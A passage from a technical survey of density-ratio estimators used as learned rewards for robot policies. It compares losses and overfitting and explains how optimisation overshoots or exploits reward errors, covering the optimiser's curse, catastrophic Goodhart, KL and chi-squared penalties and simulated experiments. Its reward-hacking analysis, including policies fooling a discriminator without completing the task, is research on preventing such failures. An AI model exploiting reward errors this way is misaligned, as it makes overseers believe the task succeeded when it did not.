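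| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0.005 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Halving a ratio adds at most 1 − log 2, about 0.31, to the logistic loss, however large the ratio is. Logistic regression therefore penalizes errors in very large ratios only weakly. But for a log reward, the error in the bottom row is by far the worst, and least squares penalizes it about 250,000 times less than the error in the top row, while the logistic loss correctly penalizes it more.

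The accuracy of least squares at large ratios also comes with high variance. Its objective contains the average of r̂² over the policy samples, which are rare where the ratio is large. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with means 3 apart, the true average of r² was 8,103. An average over 10,000 policy samples has a standard error of about five billion, because it depends on extremely rare samples. The average of the corresponding logistic term, log(1 + r), has a standard error below 0.01.

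Menon and Ong checked that the weighting visibly affects the error when the model is too simple to fit the ratio everywhere. They built three losses with most of their weight near ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively, and used them to fit linear models to 50,000 samples from each of two distributions. In all three cases, the error dipped near the ratio that the loss emphasised.

They also compared the standard losses on the usual application of density ratios, reweighting training data to resemble the test data. One task was a small synthetic regression. The other was to learn to predict sentiment from book reviews and then do so for electronics reviews. Lower is better in both columns.

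| Method | Synthetic regression, error | Reviews, share of pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 1.27 | 0.158 |
| KLIEP | 0.69 | 0.150 |
| uLSIF | 0.70 | 0.137 |
| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.132 |
| Exponential | 0.67 | 0.202 |

Fitting the ratio directly gave no advantage over logistic regression here. But this is weak evidence about rewards, because reweighting requires accurate ratios only on the training data.

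### Where no loss has any weight

No loss in this family, including the logistic loss, depends on the output for the floor state, because the Bregman average is taken over policy samples. Any difference between estimators at that state comes from the model and its regularisation. This is easy to miss because people usually pair uLSIF with kernels and logistic loss with neural networks, then attribute the kernels' effect to the loss.

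Far from the success examples, every kernel in a kernel model of the ratio tends to 0, so r̂ does too. In the radial basis function classifier from the previous section, similar kernels represented the logit, so the logit tended to 0 and the ratio to 1. The same kernels can therefore give an unseen state either the lowest possible ratio or a neutral one, depending on whether they represent the ratio or the logit.

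| Model | Ratio as the reward, far from all samples | Log-ratio as the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel model of the ratio | 0 | −∞ |
| ReLU network for the logit | 0 or unbounded, depending on direction | grows linearly, either sign |
| Kernel model of the relative ratio | 0 | −∞ |
| Network for the relative ratio, output limited to the range 0 to 1/α | anything from 0 to 1/α | at most log(1/α), no lower limit |

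The last row shows a weakness of capping the reward. A relative ratio limits the reward for an unseen state to 1/α, but that is also the maximum for a genuine success. If the network happens to output a value near 1/α when the block is on the floor, the policy receives almost the maximum reward.

Off the support, taking the logarithm of a kernel ratio turns it into a penalty on distance from the success examples, and the designer's σ sets its scale. Suppose the nearest success example lies at distance d, its coefficient is 5 and the other bumps are negligible. With σ = 1, the log-ratio is log 5 − d²/2, which is −2.9 at a distance of 3 and −48.4 at a distance of 10. With σ = 2, it is only −10.9 at a distance of 10. This reward points the policy back towards the examples, but with camera images it also penalises a genuine success whose pixels differ from every example, such as one with the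 arm in a new pose.

The logarithm also needs a positive ratio. If the nearby coefficients are zero, r̂ is exactly 0 and the program has to substitute a minimum value. A minimum of 10⁻³ gives a reward of −6.9, and a minimum of 10⁻⁶ gives −13.8. Every state whose ratio is below the minimum gets the same reward, so an untrained policy that hasn't come near the examples receives no guidance. In the four-state table, this applies to both the starting place and the floor.

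### Overfitting in flexible estimators

For images, a designer would rather use a neural network than kernels on pixels. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, show that direct estimators overfit badly with models this flexible, a problem they call *train-loss hacking*.

At a success example with no policy sample nearby, a flexible network can raise r̂ without affecting the rest of the loss. Raising r̂ from 100 to 1,000 lowers that example's loss by 900 under least squares, by 2.3 under KLIEP and by 0.009 under the logistic loss. The first two losses have no lower limit, and *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) also identifies this as the cause of overfitting. The logistic loss has a lower limit but still falls as the ratio grows, as in the earlier examples with separable data,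 so the incentive to raise r̂ is weaker but still present.

Capping the network's output doesn't solve this, because the network can still output the cap on every success example and 0 on every policy sample. Kato and Teshima tested a cap of 3 on two sets of photographs, one of vehicles and one of both vehicles and animals. The true ratio between these sets can't exceed 2, but the capped estimator still overfitted.

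Their remedy starts from an assumed upper limit on the true ratio. Choose a constant C below 1 divided by that limit. Then π − C·p+ is never negative, so with unlimited data E_π[r̂²] − C·E₊[r̂²] can't be negative either. On a finite sample it can, and the corrected loss replaces any negative value with zero:

−E₊[ r̂ − C·r̂²/2 ] + ½·max(0, E_π[r̂²] − C·E₊[r̂²]).

The first part is lowest at r̂ = 1/C, so pushing the ratio to infinity no longer reduces it. However, the assumption is strong for a reward. It requires the policy to produce every kind of success at some minimum rate, and the gripper state violates this requirement.

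In a second experiment, both distributions were normal with unit width, and their means differed by 1 in a single coordinate. Each estimator had 1,000 samples from each distribution. The table gives the mean squared error of the ratio.

| Dimensions | Kernel uLSIF | Network with least squares | Corrected network, best of nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 2.69 | 1.27 |
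| 50 | 1.79 | 8.72 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 4.85 | 1.63 |

The correction clearly helps, but the errors remain large. If the error is an average over the denominator distribution, as in the paper's theory, an estimator that always outputs 1 would have an error of e − 1, or about 1.72. From 20 dimensions upwards, kernel uLSIF did about as well as this constant estimator. In 100 dimensions, even the corrected network barely improved on it, although the KL divergence between the two distributions was only half a nat.

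Changing the loss doesn't close a density chasm either. In the one-parameter test by Rhodes and colleagues, the penalty form of KLIEP and a squared loss on the class probability also failed. The test didn't include uLSIF, which squares the error of the ratio, but the rough calculation used earlier for the logistic loss extends to it. If the nearest policy sample is at 10⁻⁴, the loss is lowest at a c of about 2.8 billion for logistic regression, 1.4 billion for KLIEP and 0.7 billion for uLSIF, compared with a true value of 500 billion. All three lack samples near the point where the densities cross, so least squares would probably do only a little worse than the classifier.

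### Rising weights and capped ratios

None of the curvatures 1, 1/r and 1/(r(1 + r)) increases with r. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) derives the loss for any chosen curvature and proposes some increasing ones, such as e^(2r). In the example with a true ratio of 100 and an estimate of 50, that curvature gives a loss of about 2 × 10⁸⁶. The method remains usable because it takes a logarithm of the model's output f to estimate the ratio, r̂ = ½·log(2f), so an output of one million gives a ratio of only 7.3. In a test with ten samples and weak regularisation, the least-squares estimates exploded and those from the new loss did not, but the new curves were flatter.

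Zellinger then used the ratios to choose settings for models that had to work on a new kind of data, in 484 tasks with text, images and motion sensors. The new loss was among the best methods in 56% of the comparisons, against 23% for least squares and 13% for logistic regression. The gains in accuracy were small. When Zellinger used the ratios to combine several models, average accuracy on product reviews was 78.9%, against 77.4% for logistic regression, and the difference on images was 0.1 percentage points. For a log reward, this weighting favors the wrong ratios, because it gives up accuracy at small ratios, where most of an untrained policy's samples lie.

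The relative ratio instead compresses large values. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) fits it with neural networks and α = ½. The loss, ½E₊[r̂^(−1/2)] + ½E[r̂^(1/2)] with the second average over the mixture, is another form of the exponential loss from Menon and Ong's comparison, and its curvature is proportional to 1/r^(3/2).

They trained the same small ReLU network to estimate the plain and the relative ratio of two normal distributions, with 1,000 samples from each. As the means moved apart, the plain estimate became very inaccurate while the relative one stayed close to the truth. With the means 8 apart, the distributions hardly overlap, so the squared Hellinger distance between them is almost at its maximum. The distance computed from the relative estimate was almost exactly right, while the one from the plain estimate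 was far too low. But in one case the relative estimate had a large error beyond x = 3, where there was little data. They attribute such errors partly to the linear extrapolation of ReLU networks and partly to how quickly the output function flattens near 0 and 2.

Part of this robustness comes from the relative ratio being easier to estimate. It compresses large values, so plain ratios of 100 and 50 become relative ratios of 1.98 and 1.96, and an estimator can be accurate without distinguishing them. Recovering the plain ratio from the relative one would bring the instability back. The compression is often useful for a reward, since a state that is 100 times as common among the success examples as among the policy samples isn't twice as successful as one that is 50 times as common.

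### Ratios from a flow model

In a *continuous normalising flow*, a network gives a velocity at every position and time, and a point that starts as Gaussian noise at time 0 follows those velocities until it becomes a data sample at time 1. The density of the result follows from how much the flow compresses or spreads the points on the way. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (Antipov, Palma and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the ratio of two distributions with a single simulation.

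In the terms used here, let u₊ be the velocity field that generates success examples and u_π the one that generates policy samples. We also write p+ and π for the two densities at intermediate times. The method takes a state at time 1 and follows it back to the noise along some velocity field b. Along that path the log-ratio changes at the rate

d/dt log r = ∇·(u_π − u₊) + (b − u₊)·∇log p+ + (u_π − b)·∇log π.

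Both flows start from the same noise, so the log-ratio is zero at time 0, and adding up its changes from there gives its value at the state. Choosing b = u₊ removes the middle term. Unlike telescoping, this method connects each distribution to noise, so it needs no mixtures of success and failure pictures. Computing each density separately and dividing would take two simulations, each with its own error.

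Poor overlap still causes trouble. The derivation assumes that the two distributions have the same support at every time. Antipov and colleagues also prove that the squared rate of change, averaged over paths and added up over time, is at least

( KL(b‖π) − KL(b‖p+) )²,

where b now stands for the distribution that the chosen field generates. With b = u₊, this is the square of the KL divergence from p+ to π, so a gap of 20 nats gives at least 400. A large value is a sign that the log-ratio has to change steeply along the path, which presumably gives errors in the networks more room to accumulate. The paper therefore suggests a field that ends where both distributions have plenty of probability. A designer of rewards can follow this advice only in part, since the policy determines which states need a reward.

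On an unseen state, the flow estimator returns the difference between two extrapolated log-densities. In the earlier example of two bell curves with means of 1 and −1, both with width 1, the true logit at x = 10 is 20. If the success flow learns a width of 0.9 instead, the estimate there is 10.6. If it learns 1.1, the estimate is 26.9. At x = 1, the same errors shift the reward by only about 0.1.

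The same flow networks can also compute each density separately, so a program could flag a state that is improbable under both and withhold the reward. A discriminator can't provide this check, but the check also depends on extrapolated densities and would need testing before use.

Choi and colleagues instead use a flow to preprocess the inputs. They train one invertible flow on both samples together, map every input through it, and run an ordinary estimator on the result. The mapping stretches both densities by the same factor at each point, so the true ratio is unchanged. In a two-dimensional test with means 3 apart in each coordinate, a classifier on the mapped inputs estimated the log-ratio more accurately than one on the raw inputs. A flow trained only through the classifier's loss didn't give this improvement. The mapping can make the ratio easier to estimate across a gap between the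 samples, but it adds no data on states that neither sample contains.

### Which estimator suits which reward

Logistic regression is the sensible default for a log-ratio reward when the discriminator keeps retraining. Its loss is sensitive to errors at small ratios, its variance is low, and it does the least to encourage inflated ratios on isolated success examples. The network's logits still need some limit, because the loss doesn't constrain them outside the support.

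When the reward is frozen, by contrast, the policy can keep returning to a state whose reward is mistakenly high without lowering that reward. If the state is a short list of coordinates, such as the block's position, kernel relative uLSIF looks preferable, with the ratio itself as the reward rather than its logarithm. It gives unfamiliar states a reward near 0 and familiar successes at most 1/α, so the policy has little to gain by leaving the examples. However, the reward gives the policy no direction in distant states, and because it is never negative, it can favour prolonging the episode.

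When the reward has to come from images, a network with a bounded output is more practical, and D is sufficient. The bound limits the size of an error, though a state with no data can still receive the maximum reward. A plain least-squares ratio from a network is hard to recommend unless the method needs accurate large ratios and the policy already overlaps well with the examples. Flow models make most sense when the designer also wants the separate densities and has the compute to run a simulation for every reward.

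A kernel ratio is the wrong choice for making the policy explore, because it gives a corridor the robot has never entered the same near-zero reward as a dead end it has visited many times.

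## Why optimisation seeks out the errors

Every estimator in the previous section targets the ratio only for the policy that supplied the samples. Training then changes that policy to raise the reward. This causes problems even when the estimate is perfect, and estimation error makes them worse.

### Overshooting an exact reward

Suppose a designer trains a perfect discriminator against an old policy with density π₀ and then freezes it. The reward is log(p+/π₀). Let q be the density of the new policy. To keep q close to π₀, designers often subtract a KL penalty with weight β:

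maximise E_q[ log(p+/π₀) ] − β·KL(q‖π₀).

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the solution for any reward r: multiply the old density by exp(r/β), then rescale the result so that it integrates to 1. Here exp(r/β) is (p+/π₀)^(1/β), so the best policy is

q ∝ p+^(1/β) · π₀^(1 − 1/β).

At β = 1, the old policy π₀ cancels and q equals the success distribution. For β below 1, the exponent on π₀ is negative, so the optimum favours inputs partly because the old policy rarely produced them.

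The earlier example had two bell curves of equal width, with means of −1 for the policy and 1 for the success examples. The logit there is 2x, so the new policy has the same width and a mean of −1 + 2/β.

| Policy | Mean | Average frozen reward | KL from old policy | KL from success distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| β = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
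| β = 0.1 | 19 | 38 | 200 | 162 |

At β = 0.5 the policy overshoots the success examples by as much as it originally fell short of them. At β = 0.1 it is 18 standard deviations past their mean. The average reward is highest in the last row, so someone who watched only the reward would choose the worst policy in the table.

The result depends on how widely the success examples spread. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the overshoot has a limit, because the policy shrinks towards a single point, the logit's peak at x = 5/3, as β falls. If their standard deviation is 2, the variance of the optimal policy is 1/(1 − 0.75/β), which grows without bound as β falls to 0.75. When β is 0.75 or less, the objective has no maximum, because a policy can always gain more reward by moving outwards than it loses through the penalty.

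Sampling can overshoot the success mean even without training the policy. In *best-of-n* sampling, a program draws n samples from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. For the equal bell curves, the best of about 27 samples reaches the success mean on average, and the best of 1,000 overshoots it, landing near x = 2.2.

### How much a frozen reward overstates

The overshoot follows from an identity. Write the frozen logit as log(p+/q) + log(q/π₀) and average it over the new policy's samples:

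E_q[ log(p+/π₀) ] = −KL(q‖p+) + KL(q‖π₀).

The first term on the right is the average reward that an exact discriminator retrained on the new policy would give. The frozen discriminator therefore overstates the new policy's average reward by KL(q‖π₀), the distance the policy has moved. In the last row of the table, a retrained discriminator would give −162 and the frozen one gives 38, a difference of 200.

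A KL penalty with β = 1 cancels this overstatement completely, however large the update is. Arenz and Neumann (2020) build an imitation method on this idea in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*. They note that a discriminator's reward is specific to the current policy and can quickly become invalid after a greedy update, so they add a penalty for diverging from the previous policy. If the discriminator is optimal, their method converges even with large updates, while the usual convergence argument for adversarial imitation covers only small ones.

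VICE's structured discriminator already contains part of the correction. Its reward subtracts the current policy's log π(a|s), so the remaining overstatement comes only from the change in the state distribution. This change is often the larger problem, because small changes in action add up over an episode. The KL divergence between whole episodes is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so a limit of 0.01 nats per step allows 2 nats over 200 steps, enough to shift a normal distribution by two standard deviations.

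A designer could try to measure the drift with a second discriminator, trained to distinguish old policy samples from new ones, but discriminators are least accurate when the divergence is large. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) used a type of network whose densities can be computed exactly to check a discriminator's estimate of a KL divergence, and reported that the discriminator underestimated large divergences.

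### Why small updates work

If the frozen logit is wrong for every policy except the old one, it may seem surprising that adversarial training works at all. The reason is that its gradient is correct at the old policy. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters. The designer wants to raise −KL(π_θ‖p+), and its gradient is

∇ ∫ π_θ·log(p+/π_θ) dx = ∫ ∇π_θ·log(p+/π_θ) dx − ∫ π_θ·∇log π_θ dx.

The last integral is zero because it is the gradient of ∫ π_θ dx, which is always 1. The rest is the ordinary policy gradient with the logit treated as a fixed reward, so the update needs no term for the ideal discriminator's dependence on the policy. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *Adversarial Variational Bayes*, prove this for a model with hidden variables, and *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (2016) derives the same KL objective for an image generator trained on the logit.

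The equivalence holds only at the policy that supplied the discriminator's samples. For a unit-width policy with mean m, the average frozen reward is 2m and the real objective is −(m − 1)²/2. Their slopes, 2 and 1 − m, agree only at m = −1. Increasing the mean from there by 0.1 raises the average frozen reward by 0.2, of which only 0.005 is overstatement. Increasing it by 2 raises the average by 4, of which half is overstatement. Increasing it by 4 raises the average by 8, all of which is overstatement because the real objective has returned to its starting value.

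The discriminator therefore has to keep up with the policy. Mescheder and colleagues warn that their encoder, which corresponds to the policy here, collapses to a deterministic function if it trains against a fixed discriminator. They prove that any equilibrium of the alternating procedure is optimal, but not that the procedure reaches one.

The bell curves show how retraining the discriminator can fail. Suppose an exact discriminator is retrained after every policy update, and each update fully optimises the reward with a KL penalty of weight β. Each round then multiplies the policy's distance from the success mean by 1 − 1/β.

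| β | Start | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 19 | −161 | 1,459 |

Below β = 0.5, retraining makes things worse, because each new discriminator pushes the policy back in the right direction but each update goes too far. Frequent retraining works only if the policy changes little between rounds.

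### Selecting for overestimates

Real logits also contain estimation error, and optimisation tends to select overestimates. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 arm poses. Ninety are familiar, with a true reward of 1, and ten are rare, with a true reward of −1. Every estimate is correct on average, but the standard error is 0.1 for a familiar pose and 2 for a rare one. If the robot chooses the pose with the highest estimate, it chooses a rare pose about 75% of the time. Its average true reward is then about −0.5, whereas choosing a pose at random would give 0.8.

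This is called the *optimiser's curse*. Even when estimates are unbiased before a choice, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. More options make it worse. With 100 rare poses instead of ten, the robot would almost always choose a rare pose.

Most of these overestimates occur in rarely sampled regions because the counts there are small. Suppose 1,000 small regions each receive, on average, 0.01% of the policy's samples and 0.01% of the successes, so that the true logit is 0 in all of them. In a batch of 10,000 policy samples, about 368 of these regions will contain no policy samples. A set of 200 success examples will put about 20 in the 1,000 regions. By chance, about seven regions will contain a success example and no policy sample. A flexible classifier can raise the logit in those seven without limit, and the optimiser will favour them.

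The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in language models, where strong optimisation moves the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimisation comes mainly from reward errors among the outputs with the highest true quality. When the proxy reward was inaccurate for these outputs, results looked acceptable at a small KL divergence from the starting policy but collapsed as the divergence grew. Logit rewards are vulnerable to this failure because the logistic loss only weakly penalises errors in large ratios.

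Accuracy on ordinary held-out data gives little warning of the problem. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained reward models on preferences between pairs of robot clips. Their planner sampled 256 action sequences around the plan of a policy cloned from demonstrations, scored them, and executed the first action of their weighted average. In a simulated drawer-opening task, a reward model trained on 500 labelled pairs ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. When the planner gave nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring sequences, average return fell from 707 to 504 and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. In one recorded episode, the arm moved to a part of the workspace that the training data didn't cover. Their reward models weren't discriminators, but held-out accuracy has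 the same limitation for discriminators.

### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

A KL penalty is the usual protection against these errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

The construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the old policy earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for t ≥ 1. The new policy earns a reward above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

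| Threshold t | Share of extreme rewards under new policy | Rise in average reward | KL from old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

As the threshold goes up, the same rise in average reward requires less and less KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the reward is heavy-tailed only because of error, and true utility has light tails, such a policy has no better average utility than the old policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

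An exact logit can rarely be large on samples from the old policy, π₀. Its exponential is the density ratio, which averages at most 1 under π₀, so by Markov's inequality the share of policy samples with a logit above t is at most e^(−t). That is at most 0.7% of samples for logits above 5, and one in 22,000 for logits above 10. The bound also provides a simple check on a learned logit, after correcting for class sizes. If 5% of fresh policy samples have logits above 5, the network isn't returning a correct log-ratio. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the logit is correct in states the policy rarely visits.

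A learned logit is not guaranteed to have light tails. A ReLU network's output grows at most linearly with its input, so images with bounded pixels give bounded rewards, but an unbounded input with heavy tails, such as a velocity reading with occasional spikes, can give heavy-tailed rewards. Using D itself or a clipped logit as the reward rules out heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward for this reason, although they note that clipping can distort a task whose true rewards are extreme.

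Their positive result needs stronger assumptions, which the logit doesn't meet. They prove that weakening the KL penalty raises average utility without limit if error and true utility are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit. For the bell curves, we could take log p+ as the true utility and the rest of the logit, −log π₀, as the error. Both are functions of the same x, so they aren't independent, and log p+ has a maximum. The theorem also seems to need lighter tails than stated. Its definition counts exponential tails as light, but with such tails the optimal policy doesn't exist once β is small, as happened for the widely spread success examples.

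The assumption that error is independent of true quality is hard to weaken. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but selecting for ever higher reward brings average quality back to 0, because nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with large errors.

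Zhang and colleagues replace KL with Rényi divergences, which penalise large density ratios more heavily. The optimal policy then drops every input whose reward is below a threshold and weights the others by a power of the excess, the amount by which their reward exceeds the threshold. In one common case the weight is proportional to the excess, so an input with an excess of 10 gets 10 times the weight of an input with an excess of 1. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the factor would be e⁹, or about 8,100. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits the rise in reward even for a family of heavy-tailed rewards. However, their theorem requires control of both tails, so a designer would have to clip any logit of exactly −∞.

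### Penalising unfamiliar states

A limit on reward inflation still doesn't show that the task goes better. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound on the true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions of a base policy. For a new policy that visits only state–action pairs the base policy also visits, they show

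true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ),

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average of (q/π₀)² under the base policy, minus 1. It compares occupancy measures, so it covers the states a policy reaches as well as its choice of actions.

A three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the bound at work.

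| Output | Probability | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Learned reward and true quality have a correlation of 0.88 under the original probabilities, but an unrestricted optimiser always chooses the third output, which lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.4. That policy has a χ² of 49, for which the bound allows a loss of up to 2.4 standard deviations. The actual loss is 2.2. A policy that always chooses the first output has a χ² of only about 1. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.5 standard deviations for this policy, and the actual gain is 1.0. An optimiser that maximised the bound would therefore prefer the first output to the third.

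The penalty is conservative. For the equal bell curves, if the frozen logit has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, the bound among unit-width policies is highest at a mean of about 0.07, only just over halfway to the success examples.

For a success discriminator, the theorem covers policies that make existing successes more common, but its assumptions fail for the discovery of a first success, which is when the designer most needs them. If an untrained robot never gets the block onto the mark, its true success reward is constant and has no correlation with anything. A new way of succeeding also lies outside the theorem, because the base policy has never visited the states involved and χ² is infinite.

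Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty with hand-written proxy rewards. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For each penalty it uses the weight that worked best, and choosing the weight this way requires access to the true reward.

| Method | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
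| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions but brought patients to very different glucose levels. This explains why the penalty on actions didn't help there.

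The χ² divergence between occupancy measures has no closed formula, so the program estimates it with a discriminator that compares the new policy with the base policy. Errors in this discriminator are less dangerous than errors in a success reward, because if the new policy enters a state that the base policy never visits, the retrained discriminator gives that state a high penalty. The size of the penalty is still unreliable, because discriminators tend to underestimate large divergences and the penalty depends on the exponential of the logit.

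Bakshi and Bose prove a similar bound for a planner choosing among its own proposals. The true gain is at least the predicted gain minus σ·√χ², where σ is the spread of the scoring error across those proposals. No smaller correction is valid for every possible error, and if σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee an improvement. For best-of-n sampling, √χ² is √(n − 1), so the correction grows much faster with n than the predicted gain does. The best of 1,000 normally distributed scores is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but the correction is 31.6σ, so a gain is guaranteed only if σ is below about a tenth of the scores' standard deviation.

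Other recent results favour limited optimisation. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer version of best-of-n, which favours higher-scoring samples but doesn't always choose the highest. It finds that with an imperfect reward, each n has a best level of softness. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable optimiser of a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under some conditions, a suitable proxy with little information can still improve on present performance if the optimiser's capabilities are restricted enough. These theorems show that a good level of restriction exists, but finding it requires some knowledge of the reward's errors.

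### What retraining corrects

Retraining seems to provide that knowledge, because the policy itself finds the errors. Fu and colleagues warned that a policy can exploit a plain success classifier as easily as a hand-written reward. VICE lowers the logit of an overrated state once the policy has visited it, provided the classifier can distinguish that state from a success, as in the earlier example of the arm blocking the camera.

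The correction may need many rounds. In the arm-pose example, about 13% of the rare poses have a higher estimate than every familiar pose, so 1,000 rare poses would include about 130 overrated ones. If correcting one leaves the others unchanged, the policy could try all 130 before it settles on a familiar pose. Real networks generalise between similar poses, which may reduce the number of visits but may also lower the logit of a genuine success that looks similar.

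Retraining provides no evidence about an overrated region until the policy visits it. Arenz and Neumann make the same point about ratio estimates in regions that neither the policy nor the expert visits. Which errors retraining can correct therefore depends on where the policy explores.

Retraining also can't correct errors in features that the classifier doesn't observe. Suppose a block on the mark looks the same in overhead camera images as a block that the gripper is holding just above it. If the policy learns to reproduce the success pictures by holding the block there, the visible distributions match, so the exact discriminator outputs D = 1/2 everywhere. Training has converged, but the policy has never completed the task. The discriminator in *TAD* never observes the object, so the same kind of failure is possible there.

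Corrections can also disappear if the negative pool contains only current policy samples, because a bad state leaves the pool once the policy stops visiting it. The loss then no longer constrains the logit there, and later updates to the network can raise it again. Even exact logits change back. For the equal bell curves, the logit at x = 3 is 6 when the policy's mean is −1. It falls to −2 when the mean moves to 3, then returns to 6 if the mean moves back.

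Keeping older samples in the negative pool reduces this forgetting. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) do this in *Rank2Reward*, a method for learning robot rewards from videos. They train one network on expert videos alone to estimate progress, and warn that a policy would exploit this score in unfamiliar states. To discourage that, they add a weighted discriminator logit that penalises leaving the expert's states, and draw the discriminator's negatives from a buffer of past policy samples.

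The buffer introduces a bias, because the logit now compares the success examples with a mixture of policies. By the same identity as before, it overstates the current policy's average reward by the KL divergence from the current policy to that mixture. If a fraction w of the pool comes from the current policy, the overstatement is at most log(1/w), since the mixture is at least w times as dense as the current policy everywhere. This bound is 0.7 nats for a pool that is half current and 4.6 nats for one that is 1% current. Mixing old and new samples in equal parts therefore seems a reasonable compromise, since it limits the bias and keeps some samples of earlier mistakes in the pool.

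### When successes become negatives

The most awkward problem with retraining is that the policy's own successes enter the negative pool with label 0. If a share s of the policy's samples are successes with the same distribution as the examples, the exact logit for a success is log(1/s).

| Share of policy samples that succeed | Reward for a success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.7 |
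| 100% | 0 |

With exact densities, this decline is fairly harmless while the policy still fails sometimes, because failures still get a reward of −∞. With finite samples, the discriminator has to separate the user's successes from the policy's. Since both complete the task, it can do so only through incidental details, such as the lighting or the angle of the gripper. If the user always withdrew the arm to the left and the policy withdraws it to the right, retraining will lower the reward for a good result. A frozen discriminator would at least leave that reward unchanged.

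Labels from a person avoid this problem, because a person can mark the policy's successes as successes. Bakshi and Bose tested something close to this in the drawer task, using simulated preference labels. They kept the total at 500 labelled pairs but took half of them from the planner's own episodes. Under their hardest search, the average return rose from 504 to 834, and the drawer opened in 8 of 10 runs instead of 11 of 20. Ten runs is a small sample, and the cloned policy scored 898 without any search. When they also trained five reward models on the new labels and subtracted the models' disagreement from the average score, the return rose to 975 and the drawer opened every time.

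## Experiments in simulated control

A simulator records where every object is, so an experimenter can compute the true score, withhold it from the policy during training, and use it afterwards as a check. If a policy exploits its learned reward, that reward rises while the true score stays low. Most of the studies below report only the true score, so a low score may mean that the policy exploited the learned reward, or that the reward was too flat to learn from.

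### A frozen classifier against VICE

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a frozen success classifier on three tasks. In Maze, a point mass moves through a small maze to a goal, and the classifier receives overhead images. In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a goal three metres away, and the classifier receives joint angles and coordinates. Pusher is the cylinder-pushing task described earlier. For reference, they also trained policies on the true outcome, with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table covers the setting in which the event should happen at every step. It gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, with the spread in brackets.

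| Task | Success states | Frozen classifier | VICE | True 0-or-1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

With the frozen classifier, the ant finished almost as far from the goal as it started. In the "at least once" version of the task, it finished 3.93 from the goal, farther than it started, while VICE's ant finished 0.62 away. A false maximum would produce this movement away from the goal, though aimless drifting under a flat reward could look the same. The Maze result is much weaker evidence. If the bracketed figures are standard deviations, the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.16, so five runs are too few to establish it.

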